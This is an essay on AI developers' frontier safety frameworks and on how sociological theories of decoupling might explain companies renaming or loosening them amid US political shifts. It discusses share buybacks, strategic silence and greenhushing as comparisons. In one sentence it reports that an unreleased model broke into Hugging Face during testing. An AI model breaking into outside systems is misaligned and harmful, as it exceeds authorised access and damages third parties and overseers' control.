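# Do theories of organisational decoupling predict how AI developers rename or scale back their safety commitments?

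## AI safety frameworks and the change in political climate

In sociology, organisational decoupling is the separation of what an organisation says from what it does, as when a firm adopts an official policy to satisfy outsiders and then goes on working much as before. The companies that build the most capable AI models may be a recent example. Since 2023, twelve AI developers have published policies on how they will test their models for catastrophic risks and what they will do if a test goes badly. Several have since rewritten those policies, in some cases under a new name. Over the same period, the United States government went from asking companies for safety promises to treating much talk of AI safety as an obstacle.

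When a company softens a published promise in such a climate, the new wording alone does not show that the company has become less careful or that politics caused the change. A company can change either its promises or its staff's practices without changing the other, and its reasons may have nothing to do with US politics.

### Four things that can change separately

A *label* is the public name of a programme, team or policy. A *commitment* is a published statement in which an organisation binds itself, firmly or loosely, to a practice. *Practice* is what the organisation does, regardless of what it has published. The *outcome* is the result the policy is meant to produce, such as fewer dangerous models in public hands.

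A hypothetical company publishes a "Biosafety Promise". It commits to having outside biologists spend four weeks before each release trying to get the new model to help them make a dangerous pathogen, and to holding back any model that gives real help.

It would be relabelling if the company retitled the document "Model Security Standard" but left the rest of the text unchanged, and the same biologists still came for the same four weeks.

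Or suppose the company keeps the title but changes "will" to "may, where appropriate", while the biologists continue their tests. The company has scaled back its commitment but not its practice. A reader of the document could easily conclude, wrongly, that the testing had stopped. The change still benefits the company, which can now stop the tests without breaking its word.

It could also leave the document as it was and, short of time before a launch, give the biologists only four days. It would then be doing less than before, and nobody could tell from the website. If this became routine, it would be policy–practice decoupling, in which an organisation has a policy that it does not carry out or regularly breaks.

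The outcome can also change on its own. If the name, the wording and the four weeks all stay the same, but newer models become good at a kind of laboratory work that the biologists' questions do not cover, dangerous models will pass. This is means–ends decoupling, because the company does everything it promised but the promise does little to achieve its purpose.

Anyone with an archived copy can check a policy's label or text. Outsiders can learn about practice only through staff, auditors, test reports or leaks, and the outcome of a policy against rare catastrophes may not be visible until one happens. Public argument about AI developers therefore relies heavily on labels and texts, which bear least directly on safety.

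### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its most capable AI models for severe risks and acting on the results. The names vary (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework), but *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes a common structure in which the developer sets capability thresholds, evaluates whether a model has crossed one, and specifies what happens if it has. The developer promises that certain protections will come first if a model turns out to have dangerous abilities, not that it will never build such a model.

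Developers start with threat models, meaning plausible routes from an AI system to a catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, compared all twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common threats were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each route, the developer describes a level of ability that would call for stronger protection. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set one such threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

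Evaluations test whether a model is above or below the capability threshold. A careless test can miss an ability that a determined user would find, so some developers also commit to drawing out the model's full capability during testing. There are two kinds of safeguards. One protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without its owner's controls. The other limits what users can get from a model after release.

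The last element of a framework is the consequence if the safeguards are not ready. The second version of OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the "High" threshold must have adequate safeguards before release, while a model at the "Critical" threshold must have them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

The frameworks differ in what they include. METR found that all twelve include safeguards on deployment and eleven include protection of model weights. Nine include capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting a release, eight include conditions for halting development, and seven include an intention to elicit full capabilities. The frameworks also differ in how firmly they are worded. OpenAI wrote that "we do not deploy" a model at the High threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, whereas xAI, Elon Musk's AI company,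 described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

Loose wording makes decoupling harder to detect, because nobody can show that a company broke a promise that did not specify exactly what the company would do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which covers the same twelve companies, criticises the commitments as often too vague for an outsider to predict a company's decisions or determine whether it kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54% on the paper's scale, three times the current median.

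### From the White House to Seoul

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House, and the seven companies made eight voluntary commitments. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, gives the full text. The companies promised security testing before release, partly by independent experts, covering risks that included biological and cyber threats. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, develop ways of marking AI-generated content, report on their systems' effects on fairness and bias, and prioritise research on avoiding discrimination. None of the eight commitments required a particular decision in response to a particular test result.

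That link came from a separate idea that METR introduced the same year. Anthropic published the first policy built on it in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a "beta" policy in December.

The Seoul commitments made publishing a safety framework a general expectation. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to publish one by the next summit, in France. Four more joined later. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how they chose them. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

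The signatories also agreed that their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that they tell the public and give reasons. A company that loosens its framework and publicly explains why can therefore argue that it is still keeping its Seoul commitments.

The Seoul text includes much of the White House list as current best practice, such as the protection of weights and research on societal risks, but it omits the references to bias, fairness and discrimination. The most likely reason is that the Seoul document concerns severe risks. It appeared eight months before Donald Trump returned to office, but a reader who compared the two texts without checking the dates might well have seen the omission as a retreat under political pressure.

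The table gives the twelve developers with a framework, from the versions and dates that Zhu collected up to July 2026.

| Developer | Framework | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2, April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.1, April 2026 |
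| Naver | AI Safety Framework | June 2024 | 2.0, July 2026 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | July 2024 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, now Advanced AI Scaling Framework | February 2025 | 2, April 2026 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | February 2025 |
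| xAI | Risk Management Framework, now Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | February 2025 (draft) | June 2026 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | February 2025 | February 2025 |

Three of these frameworks predate the Seoul summit, Google DeepMind's by four days, so the summit cannot have prompted them. Seven others appeared in the month of the deadline. When METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, eight signatories had not published a framework for severe risks, among them the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

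The list of titles does not include every document a company has. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new laws, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Most risk management in the industry remains voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, though California and the European Union have begun to impose legal duties concerning frameworks.

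### The political climate, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 and 2024, governments were an eager audience for safety pledges. An audience here means any group whose approval or resources an organisation needs. President Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI in October 2023, and the US launched an AI Safety Institute in November. The G7 agreed a code of conduct for developers, which Biden's AI adviser Ben Buchanan said was "built heavily upon" the White House commitments. The UK government announced that 27 nations had agreed in Seoul to work together on thresholds for severe AI risks.

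The enthusiasm had limits even then. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that France, Germany and Italy were already opposing EU rules on general-purpose models in late 2023, with France keen to protect Mistral. Trump's election a year later cannot explain that opposition.

The US government's position on AI changed quickly. On 23 January 2025, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He had already revoked Biden's order on AI, and he now told officials to review what agencies had done under it so that they could suspend or rescind anything that stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

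On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists his four priorities: American leadership in the technology, no excessive regulation, no ideological bias in AI, and growth that favours workers. The US and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. Within months both governments had removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, and in June the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word.

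The Paris summit was also the deadline that companies had accepted at Seoul for publishing their frameworks. Six of the seven frameworks from February 2025 are dated between the 3rd and the 11th, the day of Vance's speech, so they came out after the US government had lost interest in them. The companies may have felt bound by their word, but they may equally have finished drafting already or found that publishing a document took little effort. Whatever the reason, the change of government did not stop companies from publishing.

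On 23 July 2025, the White House (2025) issued an AI Action Plan with a section headed "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", and Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that its Preparedness Framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. A forthcoming model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattack capability, and an unreleased one had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. A month later, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Every version in the table predates that surge, so none can be a response to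 it.

### What the pressure was aimed at

Much of this political shift concerned regulation, so it was not a single wave of hostility to safety. Adamson and Madhani (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, described the Paris speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Trump's January order instructs federal agencies and does not mention companies' own frameworks. Voluntary testing by developers is not regulation, and a politician who dislikes regulation might even prefer it.

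Diversity language came under a different kind of pressure, which was financial. The July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), published in the Federal Register, allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Trump named diversity, equity and inclusion as the main problem. Contracts must require compliance with both principles, and if an agency ends a contract for non-compliance, the supplier pays the decommissioning costs. A company that sells to the government therefore has a clear reason to reconsider what it has published about bias, but the order gives it no reason to stop testing whether its models could help someone make biological weapons.

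The administration was fairly supportive of such testing. Vance acknowledged in Paris that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window", and Hodges (2025) quotes the remark with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. The Action Plan has a section on federal evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, which Bullock (2025) praised in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. The renamed American institute kept the job of evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

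Military use is a separate issue from safety frameworks. Armed forces that buy a model may object to limits on how their staff use it, but such limits are normally set in contracts and usage policies. A framework covers what the developer tests for and how it responds to the results. A company could therefore give way completely on limits to military use without changing its framework.

Kraus writes that some Republicans see much of the talk about "AI safety" as a cover for progressive social policy. Senator Ted Cruz accused one AI policy non-profit of promoting safety standards in line with Biden-era censorship on race and gender. The suspicion had some basis, since the 2023 White House commitments listed security testing and bias research together. Kraus thinks the administration may therefore distrust any discussion of AI risk, including the parts with no partisan content. If so, using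 the word "safety" could hurt a developer in Washington even if no official objects to the testing itself.

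## How organisations separate what they say from what they do

The standard account of decoupling, the gap between an organisation's official policy and its daily work, grew out of research on schools. American schools followed strict rules about teachers' credentials and how pupils were classified, but those rules had little to do with how teachers taught. Meyer and Rowan (1977) turned this observation into a general theory in *Institutionalized Organizations*, and most later work on decoupling starts from that theory.

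### Legitimacy, daily work and good faith

Every large organisation has what sociologists call a formal structure, which is a chart of its offices, departments and programmes, with goals and policies that connect them. Older theories, which drew on Max Weber, assumed that organisations have these structures because the structures coordinate work efficiently. But researchers who observed organisations repeatedly found that staff broke the rules and that decisions had no effect. If the structure often fails to control the work, efficiency cannot fully explain why organisations keep adding to it.

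Meyer and Rowan's explanation was legitimacy, the general acceptance that an organisation is proper and deserves support. Society has ideas about what a responsible organisation contains, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan called these ideas myths because people take them for granted without checking whether they work. Adopting them helps an organisation obtain money and defend itself when something goes wrong, and an organisation without them looks negligent. For example, a No Smoking sign protects a building's owner from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it. Names also matter. Meyer and Rowan wrote that "affixing the right labels to activities can change them into valuable services."

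These structures often interfere with the work. They cost money, and general rules suit particular cases badly, as when a government curriculum does not fit the pupils in the room. Rules from different parts of society may also contradict each other. An organisation that refused to conform would lose support. If it conformed rigidly and cut itself off from outside dealings, people would soon notice that it could not do its job. Admitting that its structure does not fit its work would destroy the legitimacy it was seeking, and promising reform would concede that its present arrangements are bad.

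Decoupling avoids this choice. The organisation keeps the structure for outsiders to see and lets its staff work as they think best. This is only possible if nobody looks too closely, so managers delegate to professionals, state goals vaguely and avoid collecting data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore their own cure rates. Inspection becomes a ritual, and accrediting agencies, boards and governments help to keep it that way because they tend to accept credentials at face value. The arrangement depends on everyone assuming that the others are acting in good faith.

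Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. Staff who believe in an organisation often work hard behind the scenes to get good results, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations perform worse overall. They expected decoupling to be more common where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. The output of a school or a research unit, for example, is much harder to judge than a car. By that reasoning, a policy against rare catastrophes is a likely candidate for decoupling, because its results are rarely visible.

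The 1977 article is an argument with examples, however, and it contains no systematic test.

### Talk, decisions and action

The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson focused on organisations whose audiences want incompatible things. In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), he treated talk, decisions and action as separate products, each of which can satisfy somebody. Suppose some of a town's residents want less traffic and others want a new road. The mayor can give speeches about clean air, the council can vote for a transport plan with ambitious targets, and the highways department can build the road, so each group gets something. This contradiction can arise without anyone planning it, because different people in the town hall answer to different residents.

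In Meyer and Rowan's account, policy and work are only loosely connected, so an organisation's statements tell an outsider little about its practice. Brunsson thought that the two could be connected in reverse, because an audience that has heard strong words may stop pressing for action, which makes it easier for the organisation to do the opposite. On that view, an unusually firm promise could be a sign of weak practice, and an organisation that is doing a great deal might prefer to speak softly to placate those who object.

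### Two kinds of gap

Meyer and Rowan mention a bus company that must serve its required routes even when there are few passengers. If its buses run on time but empty, the company is following its rule but doing little for public transport. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished this means–ends decoupling from policy–practice decoupling, in which an organisation doesn't follow its own policy. They argued that means–ends decoupling had become the more common and more consequential of the two.

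Bromley and Powell argue that organisations now face far more monitoring than in the 1970s. Auditors, rating agencies and campaigners ask for proof that a policy is in operation, which makes an empty policy harder to maintain. But staff can follow a procedure that does not achieve its purpose, and in many fields it is hard to show whether it does. Policy–practice decoupling is therefore most likely where outsiders want a policy but cannot or do not check whether it is followed. Means–ends decoupling is most likely where they check compliance but cannot measure the result. Bromley and Powell expect means–ends decoupling to make organisations more complicated internally, keep them constantly reforming and divert resources from their main goals.

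Executive pay provides an example of policy–practice decoupling. Many American companies adopted long-term incentive plans, which were supposed to pay chief executives partly in shares so that their interests would match those of shareholders. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) reports that companies granted no shares under 54% of these plans.

Managers may fail to carry out a policy even when they intended to. In *Decoupling revisited*, a study of American non-profits, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) distinguish a lack of will from a lack of capacity. A small charity may adopt a strategic plan in earnest and then find that it has no one to carry it out.

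Frank Wijen, who studies environmental and social standards, argued in 2014 that stricter enforcement can narrow the gap between policy and practice but widen the gap between practice and results, because uniform rules make companies easier to police but less able to adapt to local conditions. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to calling both gaps "decoupling", which they say blurs a concept that used to be fairly clear. In their view, a policy that exists for show raises the problem of how an organisation keeps its legitimacy, while an ineffective policy is a technical problem of costs, design and performance.

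They have a point, at least about evidence. If an AI developer carries out all the tests it promised and the tests miss a dangerous ability, it has not behaved as Meyer and Rowan predicted. It may be working on a hard problem. Researchers still use the term, however. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) applies it to corporate social responsibility, on the grounds that scholars need to move from asking whether companies carry out such programmes to asking what the programmes achieve.

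### Five responses to outside pressure

Decoupling is only one way an organisation can respond to pressure. Christine Oliver's *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991) lists five, in order of increasing resistance. The imaginary company whose "Biosafety Promise" gave outside biologists four weeks with each new model can illustrate them. Suppose the company has not yet made the promise and a government is pressing it to do so.

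The company could *acquiesce* and let the biologists in for the four weeks. It could *compromise* by bargaining the four weeks down to two. It could *avoid* the demand, for example by announcing the programme and then giving the biologists too little access to find anything. It could *defy* the government and refuse in public. Or it could try to *manipulate* the source of the pressure, perhaps by hiring the official in charge or lobbying to write the testing standard. Policy–practice decoupling is a form of avoidance, because the company appears to conform while protecting its work from outsiders.

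Oliver then proposed ten factors, two under each of five headings, that should predict how hard an organisation will resist.

| Aspect of the pressure | Resistance is more likely when |
|---|---|
| Cause | conforming would bring little legitimacy, or little gain in efficiency |
| Constituents | several groups make conflicting demands, or the organisation does not depend much on the group applying the pressure |
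| Content | the demand conflicts with the organisation's goals, or takes away its freedom to decide |
| Control | no law compels it to conform, or few others have conformed already |
| Context | the environment is fairly predictable, or the organisation has few ties to others in its field |

The list is useful because it identifies specific facts to check, such as who pays the organisation and whether its competitors have already complied. But it does not rank the factors. If a company depends heavily on a government that wants one thing and also on staff who want the opposite, the two factors under "Constituents" predict different responses. Oliver derived her predictions from earlier research and did not test them herself.

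### Buybacks that companies announced and did not complete

Researchers had trouble testing any of this on a large scale, because practice is hard to observe from outside. Share buybacks were an exception, since the shares a company promises to buy and the shares it does buy can both be counted. In a buyback, a company purchases its own shares, which returns cash to investors. The board approves a plan to buy a certain number, without setting exact dates, and the company announces it to the press. Management can then buy only a few shares or none.

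Westphal and Zajac followed 412 large and medium-sized American companies at a time when investors wanted evidence that executives were accountable to shareholders. Between September 1986 and December 1990 these companies adopted 544 buyback plans, compared with 148 in the previous five years. Over the five years after a plan began, companies bought an average of 9% of the shares available under it each year.

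They suspected that chief executives preferred to keep the cash, because it gave them more freedom and larger companies to run. If so, companies would buy back fewer shares where the chief executive was powerful enough to ignore the board. They measured this power by combining the chief executive's length of service relative to the directors', the share of directors who had joined since the chief executive took over, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Their statistical model first estimated which companies would adopt a buyback plan and then how far adopters would carry it out, so that differences between adopters and other companies would not distort the result. It also controlled for cash flow, debt, size and performance.

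Companies with more powerful chief executives bought back less stock. So did companies that shared a director with a firm that had left its own buyback unfinished, which suggests that boards learned from one another that they could leave buybacks unfinished. A company that had previously left an incentive plan unused was also less likely to complete a buyback, and this effect was stronger under a powerful chief executive.

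These effects are rather small. The model's estimates link a typical increase in a chief executive's power to about 0.4 percentage points less buying a year, compared with an average of 9%. The estimated difference between having links to companies that had bought all their announced shares and having links to companies that had bought none was about two percentage points. These results are better evidence that the gap between announced and actual buying follows a pattern than that power explains most of it, although Westphal and Zajac call internal politics a strong predictor of decoupling.

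An unfinished buyback is also not quite a broken promise, because the plan set no deadline and the company may have found a better use for the money. Westphal and Zajac answer that surprises such as lawsuits and price wars should affect companies at random, not mainly those with powerful chief executives. This reply works well for surprises, but it is weaker if powerful chief executives tend to run companies with better investment opportunities.

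Investors did little to close the gap. Companies in which large institutions held more of the stock carried out less of their buyback plans, although such investors were among those demanding accountability. *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998), a study of over 400 corporations across ten years, found that share prices could rise when a company adopted an incentive plan, even if it never used the plan. Adoption also made further reforms less likely, including ones that would have reduced the chief executive's control of the board, so an empty policy can also reduce the pressure for a better one.

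Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, found that companies that adopted incentive plans early were more likely to use them, while later adopters seemed to be seeking legitimacy. Unused plans were particularly common where the chief executive was powerful or the company had performed badly.

Large samples cannot show what managers were thinking. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Some managers took advantage of knowing more than outsiders, the "faking it" of the title. Others faced competing expectations and disagreed among themselves about what to do, and a gap opened between what the company said and what it did without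 anyone deciding on it. Senior managers may not even know about the gap. When this happens because the organisation's own divisions keep information from them, the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls it structural secrecy.

### How gaps close

Recoupling means closing the gap between policy and practice, either by improving the practice or by weakening the policy. Researchers have mostly studied the first route.

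András Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, studied decoupling in a government agency in a post-Communist country. The agency had adopted new budgeting rules under outside pressure, but the officials in charge did not believe in them and kept allocating money by their own judgement. To make the reform look credible, the agency also recruited people who understood the new methods. These recruits helped end the decoupling, because they tended to believe in the rules, and as they gained influence the agency began to budget as its policy described. The study covers a single agency, so it shows that this process can happen but not how often.

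Haack and Schoeneborn cite Tilcsik among several researchers whose work suggests that decoupling may be temporary. They describe another way it can end. When critics accuse a company of neglecting its environmental or social policy, its managers publicly promise to do better, then discover that people expect them to keep the promise. Haack and Schoeneborn call such managers "morally entrapped". Promises first made to defend the company gradually change what it does.

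Brunsson's reverse connection implies the opposite, since in his account talk replaces action. Which of the two happens probably depends on whether anybody follows up. Moral entrapment needs critics who remember the promise and have some way to punish a breach. Tilcsik's agency had insiders who wanted the policy to work. Without such critics or insiders, little stops a company from satisfying its audience with words indefinitely.

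The second route is quicker. A company that promised four weeks of testing but has always done four days can rewrite the policy to say four days. Its practice stays the same, and the new text is more accurate than the old one. But critics can no longer hold the company to the four-week standard, which removes pressure that might have led it to test for longer. Without evidence about earlier practice, outsiders can't distinguish this company from one that did test for four weeks and has now decided to do less.

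### When the pressure reverses

Nearly all of this research is about organisations under pressure to adopt something. Meyer and Rowan thought the underlying expectations changed slowly, and wrote that these expectations made dramatic instability in an organisation's policies unlikely. They wrote little about policies that win approval one year and attract hostility the next.

Their argument also suggests what happens when organisations drop policies. An organisation that adopted a policy to please an audience should be willing to drop it when that audience turns against the policy. If the policy had little to do with daily work, dropping it should change little. But if staff were carrying out the policy, they might continue without publicity, which is known as strategic silence, or managers who had always resented the expense might take the opportunity to stop. The 1977 theory does not indicate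 which is more likely.

Withdrawing a policy also differs from never having adopted one, because the old text remains available for comparison and the people who liked it are often still customers or employees. An organisation that wants to please a hostile government therefore has to do so in front of people who approved of the original policy. Brunsson's town hall, which offers something different to each group, may be a better guide here than Meyer and Rowan's schools.

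Some evidence suggests that an audience can change its mind about an unchanged policy. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) summarises research in which Zajac and Westphal found that investors reacted negatively to buyback announcements until the mid-1980s and positively afterwards. Buybacks themselves had not changed, but shared beliefs about good corporate practice had, and investors' reactions changed with them. Because investors came to approve of buybacks, this case cannot show what companies do with a policy that has fallen out of favour.

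Organisations can also do more than they say. Brandtner (2021) compared non-profits' answers to a survey about their management practices with about five million words of text from their websites. Professional staff and outside evaluation discouraged organisations from exaggerating, but ratings led organisations to play down practices they had.

Oliver's scheme handles a reversal better because it can also apply to pressure against a policy. Suppose the imaginary company made its "Biosafety Promise" years ago and a new government now wants the biologists gone. The company would acquiesce by ending the tests, and might compromise by shortening them. It would avoid the pressure by taking the programme off the website, or giving it a duller name, while the biologists kept coming. The factors in the table still apply, so the company should be more likely to give in if it depends on government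 contracts or if its competitors have already given in. But Oliver's scheme predicts how strongly an organisation will resist, not whether it would rather give up the name, the wording or the work.

### Whether evidence could prove the theory wrong

Theories of decoupling have a term for every outcome. A company whose practice falls short of its policy has decoupled, one whose practice matches its policy has conformed or recoupled, and one that does more than it announces is being strategically silent. Someone who chooses the term only after seeing the result can never be wrong, so the theory has not predicted anything.

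The theory becomes testable once researchers say in advance which organisations will show a gap and in what direction. Westphal and Zajac did this, and some of their predictions failed. They expected companies to learn to neglect buybacks through links to other companies that had left incentive plans unused. Direct links had this effect, but indirect links through a bank's board did not. They also expected a company's own record of unfinished buybacks to predict whether it would leave the next one unfinished, but the evidence was weak, with a significant main effect in only one of four versions of the model. Meyer and Rowan's claim that such organisations try to minimise inspection can be tested in the same way. An organisation that adopted a policy purely for show, yet invited outsiders to examine its work and publish their findings, would count against it.

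Ruling out other explanations for the same facts is harder. Schneiberg and Clemens, two sociologists who reviewed research methods in this field, warn that researchers sometimes cannot tell political and economic explanations apart from the sociological one in the data. In the buyback study, for example, Westphal and Zajac took the executives' motive from economics, where the idea that executives hold on to cash for their own benefit is familiar. The sociological theory adds the claim that a company gains legitimacy from announcing a plan, whether or not it carries the plan out.

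That claim faces a problem that Haack and Schoeneborn trace to Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker. If everyone knows that a policy has no effect on behaviour, it is not clear why the policy should still impress anyone. The theory seems to work only if the audience does not find out or does not mind. Investors apparently did not mind in the case of buybacks. In separate research, Westphal and Zajac found no sign that the market valued new buyback plans less as evidence accumulated that firms were leaving plans unfinished.

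## How firms keep a practice and drop its public name

Strategic silence means carrying out a practice without publicising it. It is the opposite of what companies did when they announced share buybacks and never completed them, which investors tolerated. IKEA, for example, has bought wood for years from forests that the Forest Stewardship Council certifies as responsibly managed, but it doesn't mention this on its boxes or in its catalogue.

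Decoupling theory does not easily explain why a firm would keep a practice but not publicise it. Meyer and Rowan explained why an organisation might want credit for work it does not do, whereas a company that changes its suppliers to earn a certificate and then keeps quiet about it pays for the work but gives up the credit.

### Companies that hid their place in a sustainability index

Carlos and Lewis (2017), in *Strategic Silence*, studied members of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list meant to identify leaders in sustainability. They treated membership as a certificate and searched members' sustainability reports, press releases and regulatory disclosures from 1999 to 2014 for any mention of it. Silence is usually hard to study because it leaves no record, but here they knew which companies had a membership to publicise and could check whether those companies did so.

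In a post for the LSE's business blog, Carlos and Lewis report that 15% of the index's members publicised their place in it in 1999, and 78% did in 2014. They attribute the rise to the index becoming better known.

Companies with a recent environmental problem, such as an oil spill or a lawsuit, were less likely to mention their membership. The chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices belonged to the index for 14 consecutive years and mentioned this in its sustainability report every year except two, when it faced a lawsuit over a plan to build offices in an environmentally sensitive area. Companies stopped mentioning their membership when the problem seemed to contradict it directly, which suggests that they feared looking hypocritical.

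The fear of being called hypocritical was greater for companies with strong environmental reputations. Few people are surprised when a company with a poor reputation has an oil spill, but if a company known for protecting the environment has one and then advertises its place in a sustainability index, critics can accuse it of deceiving people all along. Carlos and Lewis also found that this threat grew when audiences understood and valued the certificate, which makes a well-recognised label riskier to display after an incident such as a spill.

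But membership of an index is only indirect evidence of practice. A company that has just had an oil spill may doubt that it deserves its place in the index, and its silence would then be closer to modesty than to hiding good work. The critics in this study also wanted companies to do more for the environment, so a company could answer them by improving. A government that dislikes environmental programmes wants companies to do less, so a better programme would only give it more to attack.

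### Greenhushing

Strategic silence about environmental work is called *greenhushing*, by analogy with greenwashing, which means exaggerating such work. Falchi, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2022) review the reasons for it in *Why companies might under-communicate their efforts for sustainable development*. Some companies do not realise that their work is worth mentioning, and others value it for its own sake. Some fear that customers will think a greener product works less well. Others want to avoid scrutiny and charges of hypocrisy, which is the only one of these reasons that involves a threat from critics.

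Some winemakers grow organic grapes but leave the word "organic" off the bottle because such labels have lowered the price of wine, according to research cited in *Greenhush and Greenwash* (Hilton, 2025). Hilton's own game-theoretic model includes a company, its customers and an investor. The company stays silent when making a green claim costs at least as much as the investor's support is worth. This can happen without anyone attacking the company, if customers would buy anyway or are so sceptical that no claim would persuade them.

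Estimates of how common greenhushing is are rough. Hulbert (2026), in *Sounds of silence*, cites a study by Singh and colleagues that found up to a quarter of firms do it. A 2022 survey of over 1,200 executives by the consultancy South Pole found that nearly 25% did not plan to publicise their net-zero targets beyond the minimum. The survey measured something different, because a company that hides a target may not be doing much to meet it.

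Li, Moreau and Chan (2026), in *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat*, tested whether the most active companies are the quietest. They used data on 1,512 listed companies worldwide from 2003 to 2022. They scored each company's internal action on 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it applied environmental criteria when choosing suppliers, and its disclosure on 24 questions. Both scores ran from 0 to 1, and the average company scored 0.41 for internal action and 0.64 for disclosure.

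Disclosure rose with internal action up to a point and then fell, but the turning point depended heavily on the statistical method. It was an internal-action score of about 0.80 in the simpler models, 0.72 when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, and 0.45 when they also controlled for each company's previous disclosure. A turning point of 0.80 is almost twice the average score, so greenhushing would be limited to a few very active companies, whereas at 0.45 it would be common. When the researchers sorted companies into ten bands by internal action, the fall appeared only in the models that controlled for previous disclosure.

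Companies with no recorded controversies reached the turning point 0.05 to 0.13 earlier, which fits the finding about strong reputations in the sustainability index. They also disclosed less overall, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. The internal score counts policies and committees, which a company may have only for show, so some of the "very active" companies may just have a lot of policies.

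Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which publicity invites scrutiny. Even a well-run company can fail an inspection, for example because of something a supplier did, and if outsiders already think highly of the company, passing adds little to its reputation. They stress the threat to reputation, but in their equations a well-run company still gains from scrutiny on average. The gain shrinks towards zero as the company's reputation improves, until it is hardly worth the cost of publicity. In the model, then, companies stay silent at least as much because they have little to gain from publicity as because they fear scrutiny.

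Other evidence suggests that quiet companies often have weaker records. In *An investigation of how and why organizations enact greenhushing* (2025), Khan, Acuti and colleagues compared the online content of 300 hotels with their sustainability ratings and interviewed 16 people who market such services. Greenhushing, or saying little about sustainability practices, was widespread, especially among the less sustainable hotels. The marketers feared accusations of greenwashing and lacked confidence in their own practices. A quiet hotel may therefore have a good record it prefers not to advertise, but it may also be avoiding scrutiny of a modest one.

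The political climate in the United States has given companies another reason not to publicise their sustainability work. Trellis' *Why 2025 was the Year of Greenhushing* (2025), an article on a sustainability news site, quotes an employee who refused to discuss the many electric vehicles at their large American company: "Trump hates EVs. We don't want a target on our backs." The article also cites a survey of 75 companies in which 85% had maintained or expanded their sustainability programmes, but only 16% had publicly reaffirmed them.

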